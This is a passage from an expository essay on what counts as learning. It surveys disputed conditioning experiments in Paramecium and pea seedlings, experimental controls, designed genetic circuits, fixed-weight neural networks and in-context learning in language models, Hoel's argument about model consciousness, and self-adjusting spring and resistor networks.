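Donald Jensen, another psychologist, objected in 1957 that the fluid might have changed rather than the cells. Each coated wire leaves some bacteria behind, and the bacteria or their waste products might make *Paramecium* cling to nearby surfaces. Jensen found many bacteria in samples taken near the wire after training, and few farther away. Gelber's wire-only control does not answer this objection, because no bacteria entered that group's fluid.

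Gelber replied that she had routinely stirred the fluid between trials, and that Jensen had used far higher concentrations of bacteria than she had. Jensen answered that her stirring was too gentle to disperse them. Katz and Deterline then repeated Gelber's experiment in 1958 and found the same effect, but it disappeared when they stirred the fluid vigorously after the last training trial. They concluded that leftover bacteria had been attracting the cells.

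Gershman and colleagues propose that stirring spread food everywhere, so that the wire no longer predicted it and ΔP fell towards zero. This explanation seems strained, because the stirring came after training had ended and left the cells little time to learn that the wire no longer predicted food. The psychologist James McConnell raised a simpler doubt, that vigorous stirring may disturb the cells. They might then fail to respond even if they had learned, just as a well-trained rat might not run its maze right after being shaken.

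Gelber's cells did not approach the wire in the dark, which also counts against Jensen. Gershman and colleagues take this to show that the cells relied on light to detect the wire, whereas leftover bacteria should have attracted them in the dark too. A better test would move trained cells into fresh fluid, offer them a clean wire, and compare them with cells that had received the same bacteria without the wire. Gershman and colleagues consider Gelber's demonstration convincing. It is stronger evidence than her critics allowed, but without that comparison it falls short of proof. Gershman told The Scientist that Jensen's criticism stuck because it fitted people's assumption that single cells could not learn.

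Other experiments make conditioning in single cells more credible. In 1979 Hennessey, Rucker and McDiarmid trained *Paramecium* to avoid a vibration, found retention for up to 24 hours, and showed that the cells did not learn under a truly random control. More recently, Gershman's group gave *Stentor* a weak tap followed one second later by a strong one, repeating the pair every 45 seconds. Refractor's *Single-celled blob proves you don't need a brain to learn stuff* reports that after about ten pairs the cells contracted at the weak tap, and that this response then faded. Strong taps alone might make cells more responsive to any tap, so experimenters need to compare these cells with others that receive the same taps unpaired to tell whether conditioning occurred.

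### Can peas learn?

Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Learning by Association in Plants*, reported Pavlovian conditioning in pea seedlings. Each seedling grew in darkness inside a Y-shaped tube. Three times a day for three days, a fan blew for 90 minutes, and an hour after it started, blue light came on for an hour. The light came from the same arm as the fan for some seedlings and from the opposite arm for others. The experimenters varied which arm was lit, so only the fan predicted where light would appear.

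On the fourth day, the seedlings reached the fork. Peas grow towards light, and all 19 control seedlings, which had no fan that day, grew into the arm where light had last appeared. The 26 test seedlings received the fan alone, placed so that it predicted light from the other arm. Of those trained with fan and light together, 62% grew into the arm where the fan predicted light, as did 69% of the other group.

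These percentages amount to 17 of the 26 seedlings. If the fan had merely disrupted their growth towards the last light, they would have grown at random, and 17 or more would have gone the predicted way about 8% of the time. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the fan affected the seedlings' growth, but weak evidence that it guided them. In a second experiment, most seedlings trained and tested during their daytime again grew towards the fan.

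Markel (2020), in *Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants*, repeated Gagliano and colleagues' procedure with more seedlings. With fan and light on the same side, he compared 61 test seedlings with 60 controls, up from 13 and 10 in their first experiment. With fan and light on opposite sides, he compared 42 with 40, up from 13 and 9. He found no significant difference between test and control seedlings in either case (p = 0.335 and p = 0.387). The person who scored his seedlings did not know which treatment each had received, whereas the two experimenters in the original study did the scoring themselves.

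The seedlings in the two studies also differed in behaviour that did not depend on learning. All the controls in the original study grew towards where the light had last been, but Markel's had only a slight tendency to do so. He used a different variety of pea because the original was unavailable, and he had to exclude about 40% of his seedlings because they grew too fast or too slowly.

Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues (2020), in *Comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants'*, replied that the experiment could not have worked because the light was not an effective unconditioned stimulus. Training these seedlings would be like training a dog that doesn't salivate at food. They suspected that light had leaked between tubes placed too close together. Markel (2020), in *Response to comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning'*, answered that each seedling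 got most of its light from its own tube. He found it more surprising that an hour of light had determined the growth of every control seedling in the original study, since thale cress, a standard laboratory plant, has barely started to bend after an hour.

Markel accepts that his result does not rule out learning in peas, and the weak effect of his light made his experiment a poor test of it. But when he wrote, nobody else had reproduced the original result either. *Debunking a myth* reports that Adelman's review of older claims of conditioning in plants found no positive result that anyone had replicated. More recently, *Short-term transcriptional memory and association-forming ability of tomato plants* reports that after tomato plants were trained with ultrasound and drought together, one stimulus alone set off the gene activity normally produced by the other. This study measured a different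 response in a different plant, so it does not replicate the pea experiment.

### Controls for machines

Most of these controls also work for machines, which have look-alikes of their own.

| Rival explanation | Example in a machine | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | A weak battery or worn motor | Give it a different task that uses the same parts |
| Sensory adaptation | A dirty or drifting sensor | Check the sensor's readings directly |
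| Sensitisation | A general increase in responsiveness | Present the same events unpaired |
| Maturation | A script or scheduled update | Run an untrained copy for the same time |
| Changed surroundings | Objects or files left by earlier trials | Test it in fresh surroundings |

An untrained copy of the scripted cup-stacking robot would improve just as much as the original, which would show that training did not cause the improvement. This comparison is cleaner than biologists can usually make, because an engineer can start two copies of a program from the same state, while no two pea seedlings are exactly alike.

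Rescorla's control has a close equivalent in machine learning. An engineer can train one network on correctly labelled photographs, and a copy on the same photographs with the labels shuffled. Both networks receive the same images and labels equally often, but the shuffled labels can't be predicted from the images. If only the first network does better than chance on new photographs, it has learned from the connection between images and labels. For a system that learns from rewards, the engineer can give a copy the same number of rewards regardless of what it does.

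The pea dispute also shows why anyone testing an unfamiliar system should first check that the stimulus works reliably. *Behaviorist approaches to investigating memory and learning*, a primer for people who build synthetic organisms, recommends beginning with habituation, which requires only one stimulus and shows how reliably that stimulus works, and for how many trials, before anyone uses it for conditioning. The same controls can help in tests of non-living materials that change with use and of language models whose weights stay fixed, although both raise further questions about what has changed.

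### Designed learning in living cells

A system, even a living one, can pass all these tests with a capacity that someone else designed. In *Molecular circuits for associative learning in single-celled organisms*, Fernando, Liekens and colleagues (2008) simulated a network of genes that would let a bacterium associate two chemicals. In *Engineering Basal Cognition*, Pla-Mauri and Solé (2026) used well-understood genetic parts from bacteria to design smaller circuits for habituation and sensitisation, which they have also only simulated.

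In their habituation circuit, a chemical signal of strength s switches on two proteins. One is the output, G, which glows. The other, I, represses the output:

change in I per unit of time = αs − γI

change in G per unit of time = βs / (1 + I²) − λG

The constants α and β set how fast the cell makes each protein, and γ and λ set how fast each disappears. The circuit habituates because the repressor disappears far more slowly than the output. In one simulation, λ is 1, γ is 0.01 and the gap between signals lasts 9 units of time. During the gap, the output falls to about 0.01% of its level, while the repressor falls only to 91%. More repressor is therefore present when the next signal arrives than when the last one did. When the repressor level I reaches 1, the cell makes the output at half the original rate, and when I reaches 2, at a fifth.

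Sensitisation requires only a small change. The slow protein now represses a second repressor, which normally limits production of the signal's receptor. As the slow protein builds up, the cell makes more receptors and responds more strongly. Pla-Mauri and Solé also simulated a simple chain of proteins that responds more strongly to several spaced signals than to a single long one of the same total duration, if the gaps are not too long. Gelber's spacing effect therefore need not indicate anything as elaborate as an animal's memory.

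In *A genetically encoded local learning rule enables physical learning in engineered bacteria*, Prakash, Varela and colleagues (2026) put a designed learning rule into living *E. coli*. Each bacterium carries two kinds of plasmid, small rings of DNA that cells copy and pass on. A population's stored weight is the average share of the first kind. The second kind carries a gene for resistance to the antibiotic kanamycin, and a particular chemical switches that gene on. When the researchers add that chemical and a low dose of kanamycin, bacteria with more of the second plasmid grow faster, so the weight falls. In a mixture of two strains that responded to different chemicals, kanamycin changed the weight only of the strain whose chemical was present, so exposure to kanamycin alone does not explain the change.

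The researchers used such weights to play noughts and crosses. They added chemicals to represent the position on the board and gave kanamycin to the culture that stood for a losing move, while a computer model picked the move with the highest score. Over eight days, the share of possible games that did not end in defeat rose from 46% to 81%. The populations changed because some cells outgrew others, not because any single bacterium learned to play, and the researchers planned all of the training.

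Experience nevertheless changed the populations lastingly, and their play improved by the researchers' standard. These bacteria are as alive as *Stentor*, but *Stentor*'s capacity to habituate evolved, while Prakash and colleagues designed the rule by which the bacteria learn. Being alive therefore doesn't guarantee that an organism's capacity to learn is its own. More trials with better controls would not reveal whether that capacity evolved or was designed, because the controls test only what caused a change in behaviour.

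## Can a system learn while its structure stays fixed?

Textbooks usually explain learning in animals by lasting changes in synapses, the connections between neurons. The counterpart in an artificial network is a change in its weights. Sawicki and colleagues define a network as non-adaptive if its connections stay constant, even if its activity changes. Yet since the 1990s researchers have produced networks that learn while all their weights stay fixed.

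### Circuits with fixed connections

Brian Yamauchi and Randall Beer reported early examples in 1994. They used artificial evolution, in which a computer scores many random networks on a task, makes altered copies of the best ones and repeats this for many generations. Their networks learned short sequences of binary digits from reinforcement. According to Blynel's *Evolving Reinforcement Learning-Like Abilities for Robots*, they compared this task to a rat choosing between left and right in a maze.

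Each neuron in such a network has a level of activity, y, that changes gradually:

τ × change in y per unit of time = −y + input from neurons + input from the senses

The term −y makes the level decay when input stops. The larger the time constant τ, the slower the decay, so a slow neuron's level still depends on earlier input. Feedback can preserve a trace for longer. Suppose a neuron excites itself with an input of almost 10 when y is well above 5 and almost nothing when y is well below 5. If y starts near 0, it stays there. If a brief signal pushes y well above 5, the feedback pulls it towards 10 and keeps it there after the signal ends. The neuron now stores the fact that the signal occurred, although no connection has changed.

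In *The Dynamics of Associative Learning in Evolved Model Circuits*, Phattanasri, Chiel and Beer evolved circuits for a task based on experiments with the sea slug *Aplysia*. A simulated animal that can only open or close its mouth encounters two foods with different smells. Only the first food is edible in environment A and only the second in environment B, and the environment can switch without warning. On each trial the animal smells a food, opens its mouth or doesn't, and after a delay receives a reward or punishment. On random sequences, an animal is right half the time if it always responds to a smell in the same way, or if it repeats rewarded actions and ignores the smell. To do better, it must take account of smell, action and outcome together.

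Eight of ten searches with three-neuron circuits succeeded. After each switch of environment, the best circuit made one mistake and then responded correctly. It scored 99.97% on new ten-trial sequences, under a scoring rule that didn't penalise these unavoidable mistakes. It had evolved on sequences of at most eight trials but coped with up to 50. A bad experience with one food also changed its response to the other. With no input, the circuit could settle into either of two resting states, and its state recorded which environment it was in. Punishment switched it from one state to the other.

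Blynel evolved fixed-weight controllers for a simulated robot in a T-shaped maze. The reward was in the same arm for five trials, so the robot could explore on the first trial and go straight to the reward on the other four. Six of ten searches produced a controller that did this perfectly. In one of these controllers, the level of a single neuron at the end of the first trial was −1.27 when the reward was on the left and 2.11 when it was on the right. Blynel then set this neuron's level by hand, without giving the robot any experience of the maze. The robot turned left whenever the level was below −0.3 and right whenever it was above −0.1. This is strong evidence that the neuron carried the memory.

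Later experiments made the task less artificial. In *The Dynamics of Associative Learning in an Evolved Situated Agent*, Izquierdo and Harvey (2007) evolved agents that searched for food, learned which of two temperatures it was associated with, and could relearn the association when it changed. *Associative learning on a continuum in evolved dynamical networks* (Izquierdo, Harvey and Beer, 2008) extended the task to any temperature within a range. Two resting states are enough to record which of two environments an agent is in, but remembering an arbitrary temperature requires something that varies continuously, such as the level of a slow neuron.

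### State and structure

One might reply that these circuits only change their state, whereas real learning changes a system's structure. But the difference between state and structure is largely one of speed. In the notation used earlier, with activity X and connections Y, a network with changeable connections follows two rules:

change in X per unit of time = f(X, Y)

change in Y per unit of time = ε × g(X, Y)

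If ε is very small, Y hardly moves while X goes through many changes, so we naturally call Y the structure. If ε is close to 1, the equations give us no reason to call either one the structure. We can also treat X and Y together as the state of one larger system, whose rules f and g never change. Under that description, every network that learns by changing its weights has a fixed structure.

Phattanasri and colleagues ran into this problem in another set of experiments, when they let the weights change during the animal's life. Only 2 of 15 searches with six neurons succeeded, and in the best circuit the weights changed about as fast as the neurons' activity, so they worked like additional neurons. When they forced the weights to change slowly, no search fully succeeded. Real nervous systems don't divide neatly into fast activity and slow synaptic change either. Some synaptic changes depend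 on timing differences of hundredths of a second, while some neurons stay active long after a stimulus has gone.

A definition of learning should therefore require a lasting change, but leave open which part of the system changes. How long the change must last depends on the task. Blynel's robot keeps its memory for the four more trials in which it needs it, but loses it when the experimenter resets its neurons to zero. Weights survive such a reset, and changeable weights may also help with unforeseen problems. *Levels of Dynamics and Adaptive Behavior in Evolutionary Neural Controllers* reports that networks with fixed and changeable weights performed similarly on the original tasks, but those with changeable weights readjusted better when the relation between sensors and movement changed after evolution had ended.

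If learning doesn't require a change in structure, the definition might include too much. Beer had earlier evolved a walking robot whose gait improved over its first few steps, as feedback from its legs brought them into rhythm. Phattanasri and colleagues ask whether this is learning, and suggest that learning may not be a natural category. One helpful test is to give two copies of a system different pasts, then give them the same input and compare their responses. If the walkers settle into the same gait from any starting position, their pasts no longer affect how they walk. But two copies of the feeding circuit would respond differently to the same smell if one had last been in environment A and the other in B.

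### Learning procedures inside fixed weights

The feeding circuit can learn only one of two things, but a network with fixed weights can also carry out a general learning procedure. Neil Cotter and Peter Conwell argued for this in their 1990 paper *Fixed-Weight Networks Can Learn*. The network described earlier learned to multiply by three as its single weight rose from 1 to 1.8 and then towards 3. A larger network could hold the 1.8 as the activity level of a neuron and use its fixed weights to correct this level after each example, so that its outputs would improve exactly as the first network's did.

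Engineers can produce this procedure through training instead of writing it by hand. They train a network on many different problems and clear its activity between them, so it scores well only if its weights let it pick up each new problem quickly. Sepp Hochreiter and colleagues did this in 2001 with a network that learned new quadratic functions from examples. Researchers call this meta-learning, or learning to learn. A slow process adjusts the weights, and once they are frozen, a fast process learns through changes in the network's activity. Turing's answer to the supposed paradox of learning machines applies here too, since the permanent rules can stay the same while what they operate on changes.

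### In-context learning

Language models can also improve at a task within a single prompt. Suppose a prompt lists "otter: blick", "sparrow: dax", "badger: blick" and "heron: dax", and ends with "wolf:". A capable model will continue with "blick", having inferred that the invented word goes with mammals. Swapping the two labels throughout the prompt changes the answer to "dax". The weights are the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the examples. This ability, called in-context learning, became widely known in 2020 with GPT-3.

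Information in a prompt can compete with information in the weights. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (2024) tests a model with prompts such as "Cxx1h lives in Kjheergg. Where does Cxx1h live?" Before further training, the model answered Kjheergg, which it could only have got from the prompt. Afterwards, it answered Kxxh, which was not in the prompt, though it still followed the prompt for some other invented people.

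How can fixed weights learn from examples? Language models are transformers, networks built around an operation called attention, which combines information from different parts of the prompt. In 2022 Johannes von Oswald and colleagues showed that a simplified form of attention can perform a step of gradient descent, the procedure that normally trains weights. Suppose a prompt gives two examples of an unknown multiplication, 1 → 3 and 2 → 6, and then asks about 4. A network with one weight, starting at 0 and using half the squared error as its loss, would find the slope and take a step of size 0.2:

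slope = −(1 × 3 + 2 × 6) = −15

new weight = 0 + 0.2 × 15 = 3

prediction for 4 = 3 × 4 = 12

Attention can reach the same answer without computing a new weight. It multiplies the question by each example's input, uses the result to weight that example's output, and adds everything up:

prediction for 4 = 0.2 × [(1 × 4) × 3 + (2 × 4) × 6] = 0.2 × 60 = 12

This is the same arithmetic in a different order. Von Oswald and colleagues then trained small transformers on problems of this kind, and the trained models behaved almost exactly like the hand-built version. These models used simplified attention and were not trained on ordinary text, so the result shows that training can produce such a procedure, but not that commercial language models use it.

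*Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general equivalence. In a transformer, a piece of context affects a layer's output in the same way as a slight change to the layer's weights would without that context. For example, a weight of 3 multiplied by an input of 2 gives 6. If context raises the input to 3, the output is 9, but a weight of 4.5 would give the same output from the original input. This is another reason not to rely much on the distinction between state and structure. But the equivalence holds for any context, including gibberish, so it doesn't show that the change is an improvement.

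### How well do models learn from a prompt?

A real learning procedure should work on problems unlike those in its training. Least squares, the standard method for fitting a line to data, works the same way wherever the data come from. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) describes experiments by Hill and colleagues on transformers trained to do least squares from examples in a prompt. The models failed on prompts drawn from a different distribution than the training prompts, which suggests they had acquired something tied to their training data. *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers* (2025), however, proves that in-context learning can adapt to the difficulty of a problem and withstand certain distribution shifts. *The Illusion of Replacement* concludes that theorists have not settled why in-context learning works, even for the simple functions where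 it does.

*Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (de Wynter, 2025) reports one of the largest direct tests on language models. De Wynter gave four models nine tasks, such as deciding whether a string contains an even number of zeros or whether a series of moves solves a maze. The tasks used artificial symbols so that the models would have to rely on the examples they were given. Accuracy rose with the number of examples and usually peaked at 50 to 100, far more than the handful people associate with in-context learning. When de Wynter replaced the instructions with random words, accuracy started low but nearly caught up as examples were added, so the models must have been getting much of their information about the task from the examples.

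The models' best average accuracy was 94% at finding a fixed pattern in a string but 63% at checking maze solutions, although the same simple type of machine can do both. Older methods such as decision trees beat the models' average on half the tasks. The models' accuracy also fell as test cases became less like the examples, and it fell most when they reasoned step by step. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is learning in the mathematical sense, but not a robust form of it.

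This standard is demanding because de Wynter requires a learner to do well on new cases from any distribution, while the usual definition in learning theory draws examples and test cases from the same one. Many animals would fail too. A rat that has learned one maze may get lost in another, but we still say it learned the first. The models tested are also old by the standards of late 2026 (GPT-4o is the best known), and de Wynter excluded models trained to reason at length, expecting them to do better but remain brittle. The experiments therefore show limits on what those models learned from a prompt, but they don't show that the models learned nothing.

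### Selection or learning?

When a model uses its examples well, it may be using them to recognise which of its existing abilities the prompt calls for, or it may be learning something from them that its training did not contain. *The Learnability of In-Context Learning* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2023) supports the first reading. It proves that a model trained on a mixture of hidden tasks can efficiently pick up one of those tasks from a prompt, and concludes that this is more about identifying the task than learning it. The animal prompt above partly fits this reading, because the model could already tell mammals from birds, but it could not already have known that "blick" would go with mammals in this prompt.

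Experiments with labels have supported both readings. In 2022 Sewon Min and colleagues replaced the correct labels in prompts with random ones and found that this barely reduced accuracy on many classification tasks. The examples seem to have helped those models identify the task without teaching them how to do it. A year later Jerry Wei and colleagues reversed the labels, so that positive film reviews were labelled negative. Small models largely kept to the usual labels, but large ones often followed the reversed ones, using evidence from the prompt to override what they had absorbed in training.

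Allan Raventós and colleagues showed in 2023 that the right reading can depend on the training. They trained transformers on problems like the multiplication example, but with several unknown numbers, and varied how many different problems the training included. A transformer trained on few problems treated each new prompt as one of them. With enough training problems, it also solved new ones, much as a standard statistical method would. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (Azizian and Hasan, 2025) found that training data with more extreme cases help a model select the right task in unfamiliar conditions, but make it worse at generalising from few examples. *Illusion or Algorithm?* (Niu et al., 2025) describes in-context learning as more than memorisation of the training text but less than an independent symbolic algorithm.

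The difference between the two readings is also gradual. Phattanasri and colleagues' circuit chooses between two ways of responding, which may seem too few to count as learning. With three foods, each edible or not, there would be eight. They ask whether eight is enough, or a hundred, but no number marks a boundary. A learner that uses its examples to pick one rule from billions has learned which rule holds, even if its inductive bias fixed the billions in advance. The selection reading adds the prediction that the model will fail when the right rule is not among those its training made available.

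Experimenters can test that prediction with rules invented after the model's training ended. De Wynter's symbols were unfamiliar, but most of the rules were standard problems in computer science, so they may have appeared in the models' training data. A random list of word pairs would be new, but a model could pass by looking up the answers in its prompt, and the list would give it no basis for handling a new word. A better test would use a new rule with some internal regularity, and cases that differ from the examples in length or content. If accuracy on those cases rises with correct examples but not with shuffled ones, the model is probably not just selecting from a small stock of familiar tasks.

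### Updating weights after deployment

In-context learning has poor retention. A model can use an example from much earlier in a long conversation, but it starts each new conversation from the same weights. Developers can let it save notes to a file and read them later, so that the model and file together change in a lasting way, somewhat like a forgetful person with a diary.

The alternative is continual learning, in which a model's weights keep changing while people use it. The main obstacle, catastrophic forgetting, has been known since 1989, when Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a network on sums involving 1 and then on sums involving 2. The network rapidly lost the first set because the same weights stored both. Developers usually avoid this by training a new version on old and new data together and freezing the weights again before release.

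Researchers have recently tried to let models update themselves. In 2025 Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues had a language model turn a new passage into training examples and adjust its weights on them. The model then answered questions about the passage better without seeing it in the prompt, but its accuracy on earlier passages fell as updates accumulated. *Nested Learning* (2025) treats a model as a set of learning processes that run at different speeds, from the immediate effects of a prompt to slow changes in weights. It uses "in-context learning" to mean any adaptation to a given context. If parts of a model update at many speeds, the distinction between learning in training and learning in context matters much less, as it did in the evolved circuits.

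### Hoel's argument about consciousness

Hoel (2025), in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, argues that language models with fixed weights cannot be conscious. Learning and minimal agency don't require consciousness, but the argument depends on what counts as a learning system. It starts from how scientists test theories of consciousness. A theory predicts a system's experiences from its inner workings, and scientists compare the prediction with what they infer from its behaviour. The disproof then proceeds as follows:

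1. For any language model with fixed weights, there could be a much simpler network that gives the same outputs for the same inputs, and a lookup table that does so too.
2. If a theory counts the model as conscious but not the table, its predictions differ where the behaviour is identical. Hoel regards such a theory as already refuted.
3. If a theory counts both as conscious, it depends only on behaviour. No behaviour could then conflict with it, so it is untestable and, in Hoel's term, trivial.
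4. No testable theory that survives can therefore count the model as conscious.

According to Hoel, people escape this argument because they learn continually. A fixed table cannot replace someone whose response to the same input changes with experience. A theory based on learning is also testable, since learning can occur without showing in behaviour. Hoel denies that in-context learning gives language models the same escape. The model receives the whole conversation again with each new message, and the same conversation always produces the same output probabilities, so the memory is outside the model. Hoel leaves open whether models might be conscious during training, and treats continual learning as necessary but not sufficient for consciousness.

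The most obvious gap in the argument is the step from "no testable theory counts this system as conscious" to "this system is not conscious". Hoel explicitly assumes that a testable theory is true, but the true theory of consciousness may not be testable. Some researchers would instead test theories only on human beings and disregard substitutes such as lookup tables. Hoel replies that nothing a language model says or does could then count as evidence that it is conscious.

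It is also unclear whether the memory is outside the model. Hoel calls a system static if the same input must always produce the same output, setting aside randomness and changes that inputs did not cause. By this definition the evolved circuits are not static, because the same smell leads to different actions after different experiences. The software that runs a language model usually stores intermediate results from the earlier conversation, so the model only has to process the new message. If we count this store as part of the system and the new message as its input, the system isn't static either. Hoel counts the whole conversation as the input, but gives no independent reason in the proof for drawing the boundary there. Hoel speculates that consciousness might require changes that no separate memory could record and replay, which would exclude the store.

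## Can matter learn without being designed or selected to?

All the learners described so far got their capacity to learn from evolution or from engineers. Most biologists would expect this. *Evolutionary biology today and the call for an extended synthesis* (Futuyma, 2017) states the usual view that natural selection is the only known cause of increases in fitness. If selection is also the only source of adaptive organisation other than design, then matter that was neither designed nor selected cannot learn.

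Buckley, Lewens and colleagues (2024) argue in *Natural Induction* that matter can learn without being designed or selected to. They grant that brains and machine-learning programs can adapt without natural selection while running, but evolution or engineers had to build them first. So they looked for a mechanism simple enough to arise and run without selection or design. Their example is a simulated network of masses joined by imperfect springs.

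### Springs that give way

In the simulation, masses slide about on a flat surface, and springs join many pairs of them. Each spring has a natural length. In a large network there is usually no arrangement that gives every spring its natural length, so the masses settle into a compromise, with some springs stretched and others squeezed. The force between two connected masses is

force = −k(r − l) − γ × change in r per unit of time

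Here r is the distance between the masses, l is the spring's natural length, k is its stiffness, and γ is the strength of a damper that slows movement. Each spring stores an energy of ½k(r − l)², and the masses come to rest at a local minimum of the total energy, where no small movement would reduce it. A ball that rolls into the nearest hollow has also reached a local minimum, even if there is a deeper hollow over the next ridge.

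A perfect spring would keep its natural length for ever, but a real one that stays stretched for a long time becomes slightly longer. Engineers call this creep:

change in l per unit of time = (k / γₘ) × (r − l)

The constant γₘ is much larger than γ, so the natural lengths change far more slowly than the positions. If k / γₘ is 0.01 per second and a spring with a natural length of 10 is held at a length of 12, its natural length starts to grow by 0.02 per second and reaches 11 after about 69 seconds. Creep and the movement of the masses lower the same energy, but creep does it by changing the springs, as if the ground slowly sagged under the resting ball.

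Creep alone gives the network a memory. Buckley and colleagues first simulated 15 masses, with springs connecting 90% of the pairs. The masses settled into an arbitrary arrangement within about 10 seconds, and the springs then crept for about 100 seconds while the masses stayed there. Afterwards, the network returned to that arrangement from more than 98% of random starting positions. But the arrangement was no better than any other the network might have settled into.

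Finally, an occasional shock scatters the masses without changing the springs' natural lengths. After each shock, the masses settle into a local minimum, and the springs creep slightly towards that arrangement before the next shock. Over many cycles, the springs adjust to many arrangements, and the network returns more and more often to those it has visited before.

In the simulations, the network ends up in arrangements with exceptionally low energy, as measured with the original springs, rather than getting stuck in whichever it happened to visit first. This is partly because, in networks like this, lower minima tend to draw in the masses from a wider range of starting positions, so the network visits them more often and creep amplifies the difference. This effect alone would only make the network better at returning to good arrangements it had already found. The network also reaches better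 ones it had never visited, which Buckley and colleagues explain by generalisation.

### Imprints and generalisation

Pressing a key into soft clay leaves a lasting imprint of its shape, but each point on the clay's surface records only what pressed on that point. A second object overwrites the first imprint or, at best, blends with it into an average.

Suppose someone presses six tiles into a surface four times. The tiles form three pairs, and each tile can be up or down. All the tiles are up the first time, and only one pair is up each time after that, a different pair each time. Each tile is up half the time, so a surface that averaged its experience would end up at the same intermediate height everywhere and retain nothing of the patterns.

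A network with a link between every two tiles could instead record how the tiles relate to each other. The two tiles in a pair always matched, while tiles from different pairs matched only half the time. If the links give way to fit these relations, any pattern in which partners match will have low energy, including patterns the network was never exposed to, such as the first two pairs up and the third down.

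The four patterns don't prove that partners always match. The network generalises this way because its links can represent only relations between two parts at a time. This limit is its inductive bias. Buckley and colleagues call their mechanism natural induction because induction is reasoning from particular cases to a general rule.

They don't count memory without generalisation as genuine learning. This seems too strict, since someone who memorises a telephone number has learned it. A better reason for excluding the clay is that holding the shape of a key doesn't improve anything the clay does, except when someone wants to use it to copy the key.

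### Three simulated problems

Adaptation in the broad sense includes physical accommodation, such as a callus, so the imprint in clay might qualify. Buckley and colleagues use a stricter test, counting a process as adaptation only if it finds better solutions than local descent does and gets better at finding them with experience. A ball rolling downhill does neither. A slowly cooling metal does better than local descent, because heat shakes its atoms out of poor arrangements, but it doesn't improve with experience. Ashby's homeostat, a machine that rewired itself at random when disturbed, also fails the test, because it stopped as soon as the result was acceptable.

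In their first scenario, 300 masses had springs between half of all pairs. The springs defined the problem, which was to find a low-energy arrangement, and also did the learning. Creep gradually changes the springs, so the researchers kept a copy of the original network. They transferred each new arrangement to the copy, let it settle there, and measured the energy. In eight of ten runs, the best result was more than three standard deviations below the original network's average, with a median of 3.4. The logarithm of the energy is roughly normally distributed, so a single random attempt would have about a 1 in 740 chance of falling more than three standard deviations below average.

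In the second scenario, the springs that define the problem are separate from the springs that learn. The problem springs connect half of the pairs of masses, are perfectly elastic and never change. A second set of springs, a tenth as stiff, connects almost all pairs, and only these creep. At first they hardly affect where the masses settle, but as they creep, they guide the masses towards better arrangements. During a long final rest, they relax until they exert no force. The problem springs alone then hold the masses in place, so the solution can be judged without a copy. Again, eight of ten runs were more than three standard deviations from the average, and the mean was 3.0.

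For the third scenario, the researchers restricted each mass to roughly two positions so the network could represent MaxCut, a standard computer science problem. The task is to divide a network's points into two groups so that the links between the groups have the greatest total weight. In eight of ten runs, the network found solutions more than four standard deviations from the average reached without learning.

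Someone could also find unusually good arrangements by shaking the original network hundreds of times, but would have to measure each result and keep the best. The creeping network reaches good arrangements without anyone comparing them. Still, Buckley and colleagues compare it only with local descent, a weak benchmark, and not with simulated annealing, a well-known method that imitates cooling metal. The results also come from simulations, and nobody has yet shown that a network of real springs behaves the same way.

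An earlier paper, also called *Natural Induction*, describes similar simulations in which a social network and an ecological community solved logical problems and Sudoku puzzles. Models of that kind usually have a learning rule, selection or the pursuit of benefits built into them at some level. The springs matter to the argument because they need none of these and only have to creep, or deform gradually under stress.

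### Is it natural selection under another name?

One might object that this argument defines natural selection too narrowly. Some biologists apply the term to anything that persists because of its properties, whether or not it reproduces. By that definition, arrangements that the masses settle into from many starting positions might count as survivors.

Buckley and colleagues anticipate the objection that this is selection, and reply that nothing in their model survives or reproduces at the expense of anything else. The network, its masses and its springs are all still there at the end. Each spring creeps in the direction that relieves its own strain, rather than varying at random with the better variants kept. Stretching "selection" to cover every process that produces adaptation, including this one, would make it true by definition that only selection produces adaptation.

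Selection and natural induction could also work together. In *Evolution by natural induction*, Watson, Levin and Lewens (2025) suggest that selection may sometimes preserve adaptations that natural induction produced. *De-anthropomorphizing the mind* also treats natural induction as a complement to selection. Buckley and colleagues list ecological, metabolic and protein networks as places where connections might give way under stress, and they speculate about chemical networks before the origin of life. These are only candidates. The simulations show that a mechanism other than selection is possible, but they don't show that any adaptation in nature came from it.

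### Circuits that train themselves

Engineers have built a different kind of learning matter, rather than only simulating it. *Laboratory Demonstration of Decentralized, Physics-Driven Learning* (Dillavou, Stern and colleagues, 2022) describes a network of 16 adjustable resistors that learns without a central processor. People apply voltages at some points as inputs and read the voltages at other points as outputs. Current flows in the pattern that dissipates the least power, which sets the outputs within nanoseconds.

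To train the network, the researchers built it twice, with matching resistors. The free copy receives only the inputs. The clamped copy receives the same inputs, but a supervisor also holds its outputs slightly closer to the right answer:

clamped output = η × target + (1 − η) × free output

The number η sets how far the supervisor nudges the output. For each pair of matching resistors, if the voltage is then larger in the clamped copy, both resistances go up by one small step. Otherwise, both go down by one step. Each adjustment depends only on the voltages across that pair, so it requires no information about the rest of the network.

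The simplest case is two resistors in series, with 5 volts at the top, 0 at the bottom and the output in the middle. If each has a resistance of 50 kilohms, the output is 2.5 volts. Suppose the target is 3.75 volts and η is 0.5. The clamped output is then 3.125 volts, so the voltage across the top resistor falls from 2.5 to 1.875 volts and the voltage across the bottom one rises from 2.5 to 3.125. The top resistance therefore falls and the bottom one rises. After 32 steps of about 0.78 kilohms each, they reach 25 and 75 kilohms, and the output matches the target.

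With all 16 resistors, the network learned to sort iris flowers into three species by the size of their petals and sepals. It trained on 30 flowers and classified more than 95% of 120 others correctly, compared with 98% for a standard statistical method. In another test, the researchers removed a resistor every 100 steps, choosing ones whose removal did noticeable damage. The network recovered each time, even after losing nearly a third of its resistors. But it quickly forgot old tasks when it learned new ones.

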